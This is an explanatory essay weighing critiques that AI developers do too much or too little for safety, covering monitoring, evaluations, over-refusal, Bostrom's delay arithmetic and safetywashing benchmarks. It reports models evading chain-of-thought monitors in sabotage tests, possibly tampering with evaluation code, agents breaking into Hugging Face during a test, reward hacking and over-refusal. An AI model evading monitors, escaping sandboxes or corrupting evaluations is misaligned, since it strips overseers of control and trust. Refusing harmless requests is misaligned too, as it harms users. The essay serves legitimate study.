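# Whether AI developers do too much or too little for safety

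## What AI developers' safety work consists of and what the dispute is about

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude; others include Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their safety work is the staff time, money and computing power they put into preventing harm from their own models. These harms range from a chatbot helping someone commit fraud to a model helping an attacker build a biological weapon or escaping the control of the people running it. Some critics say the companies do far too much of this work, and others say they do far too little. Some of these critics contradict each other, but others mean different things by "safety work".

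### The kinds of safety work

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Pretraining sets these numbers by having the model predict enormous amounts of text, and later training shapes how it behaves. Alignment training aims to make the model pursue what its developers and users intend. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so if a model can pass a coding test by tampering with the test, training will reward the tampering. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes alignment changes that range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also ran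 a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or hacking, regardless of how it usually behaves. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes one such test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The company counted how often the model could use security flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, made public between June and August, to run code of its own choosing on the target machine. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Such a test doesn't protect anyone by itself, but a high score is a reason to add protection.

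Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model in use. One is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. Another is a filter, a separate program, usually a classifier, that reads each request or answer and catches those that look dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, its classifiers sent the highest-risk queries to safer models. *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* (2026), an Improve the News digest of opposing arguments, gives the figures that defenders of the release cite: more than 95% of sessions ran on the full model, and over 1,000 hours of outside attack testing found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets a user past the safeguards in general.

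Filters mostly check one exchange at a time, while monitoring of models in use covers longer stretches of behaviour. This matters because many models now work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. The monitor, often another model, reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and raises a flag or stops the task. OpenAI applies this to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost". The method works only as long as the chain of thought contains evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information, and that it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

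None of these protections works if the weights are stolen, because a thief can run the model without the filters and monitors and train it to stop refusing requests. Developers therefore also protect the weights. OpenAI, for instance, encrypts its checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training. But an attacker can copy much of a model's ability without the weights through adversarial distillation, which means collecting the model's outputs and training a second model on them. The second model then has similar skills and no comparable protections. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for such copying. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards.

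The remaining safety work consists of writing documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards each level of capability requires. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, use inside the company, safeguards, and capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement (helping to build better AI). Outside testers contribute results, but the developer writes the card, and most of the figures above come from companies describing their own products.

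### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer is training a new model called Heron. Before the first run, the security team decides who can reach the machines that will hold the weights, and researchers choose the data. The developer then pretrains Heron, encrypting the checkpoints saved along the way. Reinforcement learning follows inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep Heron from reaching anything outside. Most of the alignment training and some of the measurement happen at this stage. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour from one training step to the next and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run.

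Partway through training, evaluators test a checkpoint for dangerous capabilities and find that Heron can break into well-defended systems without help. Under the company's framework, that result calls for stricter safeguards, possibly long before any customer sees the model. The next stage is internal deployment, when staff put Heron to work as an agent on the company's own code, perhaps including the code for Heron's successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a separate stage between sandboxed research and external release, and OpenAI requires GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them. Safety at this stage depends heavily on monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), highlights a warning in the GPT-6.2 system card that a model could alter evaluation code or results in ways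 that look like ordinary work, and so corrupt the research behind later safety decisions.

In the last stage, release, the developer adjusts the refusals, turns on the filters, publishes the system card, and may reserve riskier abilities for vetted customers. Afterwards it monitors for misuse, fixes the safeguards when someone finds a jailbreak, and investigates incidents. Members of the public who use Heron see little of this work beyond the refusals and filters. They can't see weight security, sandboxes or internal monitoring, so people who judge a company's safety work by their own experience of the product are judging a small part of it.

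### Four questions in one

"Too much or too little" combines at least four questions. One is how many resources developers put into safety. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that Jon Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before September's public argument over slowing down, warned that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, a phrase that doesn't specify a number. Another question is whether the resources go to the right problems. A company with a large safety budget could spend most of it on keeping its chatbot polite and leave its model weights easy to steal.

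Safety measures can also burden users. Most people will recognise the complaint of over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request. Safety overhead, also called the alignment tax, is broader and covers any extra computing power or time a safety measure requires and any performance lost to it. Users cannot always see this overhead. For example, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic at first covertly limited how much the model could help with AI research, then withdrew the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

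The dispute is also about whether developers' promises bind them. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that "we also have to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling" when confidence in safety is insufficient, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The commitment as he stated it sets no required level of confidence and gives nobody outside the company a say in whether OpenAI has reached it.

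A company can do too much in one of these areas and too little in another. Suppose its AI model, Heron, refuses to tell a student why bleach and ammonia are dangerous together, because its filter reacts to any mention of toxic gas. Meanwhile, two hundred copies of Heron run experiments overnight on the company's machines, and nobody reads the logs. The student who objects to the refusal and an engineer who worries about the unread logs have equally fair complaints.

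GPT-6.2 is a milder real case. OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help and, Infobae reports, conceded that this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. OpenAI also disclosed in the release's system card, quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The release therefore restricted security researchers more and made chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable for the people who oversee agents. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose badly. The limits may be justified for a model at the Critical level, and before widening internal use the company built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. But judging OpenAI's safety work on GPT-6.2 as simply "too much" or "too little"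 would leave out either the lost usefulness or the weaker monitoring.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Much of the evidence in this dispute concerns different things: the inputs, outputs or outcomes of safety work. Inputs are the money, staff, computing power and time a developer devotes to it. Outputs are what the work produces, such as tests, safeguards and reports. Outcomes are the harm avoided. They are the purpose of the work but the hardest to observe, because they are events that did not happen.

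For example, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as mainly a way to gain time for securing weights and improving alignment. The delay is an input, and a considerable one if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Better security for the weights would be an output. Whether anyone would otherwise have stolen them is a question about outcomes, and nobody can observe the answer.

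Safety test scores are an imperfect guide to how models behave in real use. In one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned results fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026). OpenAI calls such tests proxies. When it checked some of them against real use, it found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (reasoning about what a test is looking for) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. These tests made the models look worse than they were, and other tests could make models look better than they are. Still, models that scored better also tended to behave better in production, so the scores are somewhat informative.

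Counts of real incidents are closer to measuring outcomes, but they are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, reports 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Wider use of AI would raise the count even if each model became safer, which weakens the case for critics who take the increase as a sign of failure. The database also covers AI of every sort and leans towards incidents reported in English-language media. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 between 2024 and 2025. Disclosure is an output, and less of it gives outsiders less information for judging everything else.

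### The four views

Some people think safety efforts are excessive because the fears behind them are exaggerated and the restrictions make good products worse. The most prominent sceptic about risk is Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called the fears "made up" in Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026), while many of the complaints about restrictions come from programmers and researchers whose requests are refused. Others think the efforts are performative, and use the word safetywashing for work that companies present as safety progress although it does little to reduce risk. Departing employees such as Benton commonly argue that safety work is worthwhile but underfunded for the pace at which models improve. Advocates of regulation argue that commitments are weakly enforced, because the companies that make them also judge whether they have kept them. Some people,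 such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, fit none of these groups. According to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026), he thinks each company is responsible for its own safety and that competition and liability give it enough reason to act.

Two opposing camps accuse AI developers of doing safety work for show. One thinks the danger is small and that talking about it is good for business. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype and of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the companies it should restrain. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute questions the companies' motives more gently. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The other camp thinks the danger is enormous and the safety work far from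 adequate. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), grants that the major companies test their models before release but doubts that the tests have real consequences. Both camps would welcome evidence that a given safeguard does nothing, but the first would conclude that the company should drop it and the second that the company should build a much stronger one.

In 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt to AI development, the argument was mostly about systems that did not yet exist. Amodei later said he had seen little sense in slowing down models too weak to act coherently on their own. Over the next two years, safety frameworks and system cards became common among the large developers. By the summer of 2026, there were actual events to argue about. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test,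 and the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, while Huang saw no need for new rules. This did not win over the companies' critics. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement on the company's risk-taking that soon had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the centre's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At the end of the month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require, among other things, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit such evaluators voluntarily,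 but in early December thezvi complained that the companies were still not giving them all the access they had promised.

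## The case that safety efforts are excessive

Safety work can delay a model, make it refuse requests, or limit some of its abilities to selected customers. People who consider safety efforts excessive usually object to one of these effects, and few want developers to stop testing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning that AI might kill everyone, makes the most detailed argument about delay.

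### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might find cures for most of what kills them, including old age. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building one to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may do better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

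Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and measures those interests mainly in expected years of life. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, launching gives people more expected years than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years.

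Since nobody has to choose between now and never, Bostrom also works out how long to wait. In this model people die at a yearly rate m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. Meanwhile, safety research shrinks the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

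(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Faster safety research lowers the risk at which it makes sense to launch, because each extra month of waiting reduces the risk by more. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch thresholds follow from the expression above.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
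|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research makes slow but real progress. The best length of wait also depends on how people value the future. If they value each year 3% less than the year before it, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best choice is not to wait at all.

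Bostrom favours a pause, but a late one, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, such a system already exists, and research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years. The pause should then last 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 3.6 months if it starts at 5%. He thinks an early pause could backfire, for example by using up the public's patience before a pause is useful, or by moving development to less careful countries. He is more comfortable with a leading developer using its own head start to take precautions, although he notes that today's leads are only a few months long.

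Bostrom's argument counts against long delays, especially those in which nobody learns anything, but not against spending money on safety. Faster safety research lowers the risk at launch in every row of the table, and his version with safety tests gives better results than the one without.

The harm from delay doesn't depend on 1,400-year lives either. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay would lead to about 520,000 more deaths. A 1-in-16,000 chance of killing everyone, about 8.3 billion people, would cause roughly the same number of deaths on average. So a month of extra safety work would save more lives than are lost to the delay if it reduced the chance of killing everyone by more than about 1 in 16,000.

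This calculation counts all lives equally, though many of the people saved would be old. If each of them gained ten years, and the average person alive today has forty left, the break-even falls to about 0.0016 percentage points. It rises if AI's benefits are larger. If AI prevented all 62 million annual deaths and gave everyone the same very long life, a month's delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.06 points. Bostrom's own assumptions give a figure near 0.2 points when the risk is low, but they imply that 2.5% of people die each year. The real share is about 0.75%, so his model overstates the deaths during a delay of a few months roughly threefold.

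Whether a month of safety work can do that much depends on how large the risk is, and estimates differ enormously. If the total risk is 0.01% and AI would really end all deaths, even eliminating the risk would save too few lives to justify a month's delay. At a risk of 10%, reducing it to 9.9% would be enough. The calculation also assumes that delaying a model by a month delays its medical benefits by a month. That is doubtful, because a rival may release a similar model anyway and, as Bostrom points out, new treatments still have to go through clinical trials.

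In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations and notes that their survival was central to Bostrom's earlier work. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes and then disputes the usual argument for delay, which is that delay may shorten the lives of people alive today, but this is negligible compared with a catastrophe that prevents all later generations from existing. Häggström adds that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking that gamble.

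Bostrom replied to similar criticism when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write. He said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered, but that its implications were worth working out. He also argued that governments do far more for living citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. That describes governments fairly, but a footnote in his paper makes the person-affecting view harder to accept. The footnote allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing just under 97% of humanity for certain, so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, would pass his simplest test. Hardly anyone would agree to that, which suggests people care about more than the average number of years lived.

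These objections mostly make delay easier to justify, because extinction is worse if future people count. But a safety measure that delays a life-saving system for months without reducing any risk is still harmful on all of these views, because people die whom the system would have saved.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that a launch changes the world so quickly. In an essay published in April 2025, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, separates the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the innovation that turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion follows, as people take up the product and gradually change how they work. Firms must reorganise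 and satisfy regulators along the way, so a model's effects needn't leap when its test scores do.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption offers little protection against criminals. In May 2026 they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that grew out of the essay, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse instead concerns where defences work best. The original essay gives the example of phishing, fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, while an email provider can examine the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages. The provider's filter also works regardless of which model wrote the message.

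Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but it benefits from a physical bottleneck, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent. The basic techniques are public, and the two think that determined states can match the best models within months. They are especially wary of governments that restrict releases over harms nobody has yet demonstrated. Such rules burden toolmakers for what criminals might do, and emergency powers can bypass the democratic process. Kapoor and Narayanan object less to testing before release, which can give defenders time to prepare.

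According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts their view of AI as a normal technology for jobs and the economy but not for safety. AI developers discover some of what a model can do only after training it, whereas electricity didn't acquire abilities that surprised the engineers who generated it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that gradual effects so far don't show that AI will remain like earlier technologies. The same piece suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may still be right, but for the opposite reason, because slowing down the defenders is especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

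The resilience argument is persuasive for phishing and many other crimes that pass through a bank, an email provider or some other gatekeeper. It is much weaker for harm that starts at an AI developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the models reached their target without any slow process of adoption. Hugging Face could have had better defences, but the most direct remedy was a better sandbox at OpenAI. The argument is also limited as a case against regulation, because it doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, according to a review of the essay in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend new work.

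### Blame for only one kind of mistake

A drug regulator can approve a drug that harms people or hold back one that would have helped them. A harmful drug has identifiable victims, and journalists and legislators will want to know who approved it. People who die because a drug was held back usually never learn that it existed. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious, even when they care about patients.

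Thalidomide is the best-known case of justified caution. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists have since attributed part of the decline to causes besides the law.

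People who think developers are too cautious see the same incentives at work in AI. If a chatbot helps someone make a poison, the conversation may end up in court, but nobody investigates when it refuses to explain a drug interaction to a worried carer. A trust-and-safety team that hears only about harmful answers will keep making the filter stricter. This would explain over-refusal even at a company whose staff want to be useful.

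People do sometimes blame developers for withholding help. Anthropic reversed its covert limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5 after researchers and developers complained. But they could complain only because they had found out about the limits, and a user who gets a worse answer without being told may never notice.

The comparison with the FDA has an important flaw, though, because the FDA doesn't sell drugs, while an AI company earns money when its model is useful and loses customers to rivals when it refuses too much. This commercial pressure discourages excessive caution and may be stronger than the fear of a scandal. The threat of blame also becomes less effective as the potential harm grows. A court can make a company pay for one poisoning, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit. A company can therefore be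 too cautious about embarrassing answers while doing too little to prevent catastrophes.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the FDA's usual standard is too strict for some deadly diseases and too lax for others. The standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, where patients have few alternatives and little time, they calculated that a chance of 24% to 28% would be best. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was below 1.5%. An AI developer that followed this reasoning would relax its filter for the carer's question and might tighten it for a request about growing a dangerous virus.

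### Who gets the strongest models

Restricting access to a model can also leave people less safe. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026), Anthropic limited the model to "a small corporate cohort" through Project Glasswing, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. Some people called GPT-5.5 "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". But in September OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity features for a small group of testers.

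Critics of these restrictions point out that defenders need the same skills as attackers. A regional hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need such a model more than a large technology company with its own security department, but the company is more likely to be invited to use it. The restrictions also affect independent researchers, who can't check a developer's claims about a model if they can't use its strongest version.

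The broader complaint is that restricting access to models gives companies power over others. A company that decides who may use its best model also decides who can protect themselves first, and those affected may include its customers, competitors and critics. Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have long made this argument. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

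Anthropic's approach has a good defence if the restriction is temporary. When a software company uses the model to find a flaw and fixes it, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who never had access to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that advance testing can give defenders time to prepare. A developer can also widen access later, as Anthropic did in June when it released Claude Fable 5 with filters on the riskiest queries, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

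But the head start works only while attackers lack a comparable model, and GPT-5.5 shows that one company's restraint may delay them only briefly. Hospitals also tend to install updates slowly. If a patch reveals a flaw to attackers months before most hospitals install it, restricting the model protects the developer's partners much better than everyone else. To answer its critics, a developer would need to include small organisations early and publish how it chooses them.

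### Who made these arguments in 2026

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected fears about AI. *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* (Financial Express) reports that he told CBS News there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that it was "irresponsible" to frighten people. He also described the fears as "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Nvidia sells chips that developers use to train their models, so Huang could lose a great deal of money in a slowdown. That is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

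Huang's position on safety work is milder than these quotations suggest. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that he had said only weeks earlier that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents. Huang also defends some existing regulation. He suspects companies calling for a slowdown want protection from liability, and told CBS they were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". He objects to talk of doom and to a coordinated slowdown, but seems to regard containing agents as ordinary engineering.

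Zuckerberg likewise objects to collective measures, since he thinks competition and liability give each company enough reason to be careful. Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown either, but Financial Express quotes a company statement that models need "rigorous testing and strong safeguards" before release. Neither he nor Amazon argued that developers should test less.

The Trump administration has been more openly impatient with making safety a priority. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". But in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan mentioned reports of a planned executive order under which companies would voluntarily have their models evaluated before release. The administration's objection to binding rules apparently didn't extend to every kind of testing.

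The Trump administration's clearest attack on a developer's own restrictions came from the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February President Trump, who called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case continued.

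Much like the complaint about concentrated power, the Pentagon's argument is that elected officials and the law should decide how the military acts, and that a supplier that can veto lawful operations has authority no voter gave it. Anthropic answered that its models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI can learn by combining scattered personal data. Ordinarily, a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon may buy from someone else. The government went further and tried to punish Anthropic for refusing. If that succeeded, other developers would have a reason to drop safeguards that their engineers consider necessary.

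## The case that safety efforts are performative

Critics who call safety efforts performative think most of what AI companies present as safety work requires little sacrifice, reduces little risk, or mainly makes the companies look responsible. Anthropic put government business at risk to keep its limits on how the military could use Claude, but these critics think such cases are rare.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

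The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word greenwashing in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. Westerveld suspected the real reason was the money the hotels saved on laundry. In 2022 *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, proposed a similar word for AI. Its main example of greenwashing is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it, though a footnote adds that this claim may be misleading. The AI example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

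Even by the post's account, greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels probably save a little water, whatever the hotel's motive. An accusation of safetywashing can therefore be about effects or about motives. Evidence that a company does safety work for selfish reasons isn't necessarily evidence that the work is useless, or vice versa, since sincere researchers can spend years on something useless.

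Critics who think the danger is small usually attack the developers' motives. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said in May 2025 that losing control of AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic was exaggerating them without evidence and had "an agenda". By October he was accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In this view, warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful the product is and encourage rules that suit the company.

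Safety advocates are more likely to criticize the effects of safety efforts. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it starts a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract talented people and rivals copy the practices to compete for them. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that this works. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes others race too, and he considers its "top" still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, even sincere safety work could do harm by making a dangerous project look acceptable.

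### Safety scores that only track capability

Suppose Heron's developer announces that the model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on a test of truthfulness. If every larger model does better on that test, the developer has shown only that Heron is larger. In a 2024 paper with the same title as the LessWrong post, researchers led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety checked how many safety tests have this problem.

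Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, began by measuring general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test would count for more because of its units. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighting of the 12 tests that spread the models out as much as possible. A model's capability score is the weighted sum

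score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. Models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others, so this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next, the researchers ran the models on each safety benchmark, scored the results so that higher always meant safer, and compared them with the capability scores. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. It is 100% if the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, and −100% if the order is reversed. The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues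 treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Resistance to deliberately confusing text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
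| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting an automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful ways to win text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability, including the first five in the table. The benchmarks for bias and jailbreaks mostly measured something else. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so developers cannot expect these problems to disappear as models improve. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's senior author, helped create some of the benchmarks that tracked capability, including ETHICS.

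The study's clearest example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 70% sure of each answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is 95% sure and right 95% of the time. On the Brier score, a common measure of error where lower is better, the first model scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05. A developer could report that as a large improvement in calibration, although the gain comes entirely from accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

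None of this requires dishonesty. Ren and colleagues mention public relations as one cause, but also grant applications and the habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research. They criticise Google DeepMind for using part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety metric when that part has a correlation of 76.8% and BBQ's creators included it only for comparison.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, even if the developer deserves no special credit for safety. A developer can also use TruthfulQA fairly by comparing the same model trained with and without a new method. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but argue that researchers soon stop making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular.

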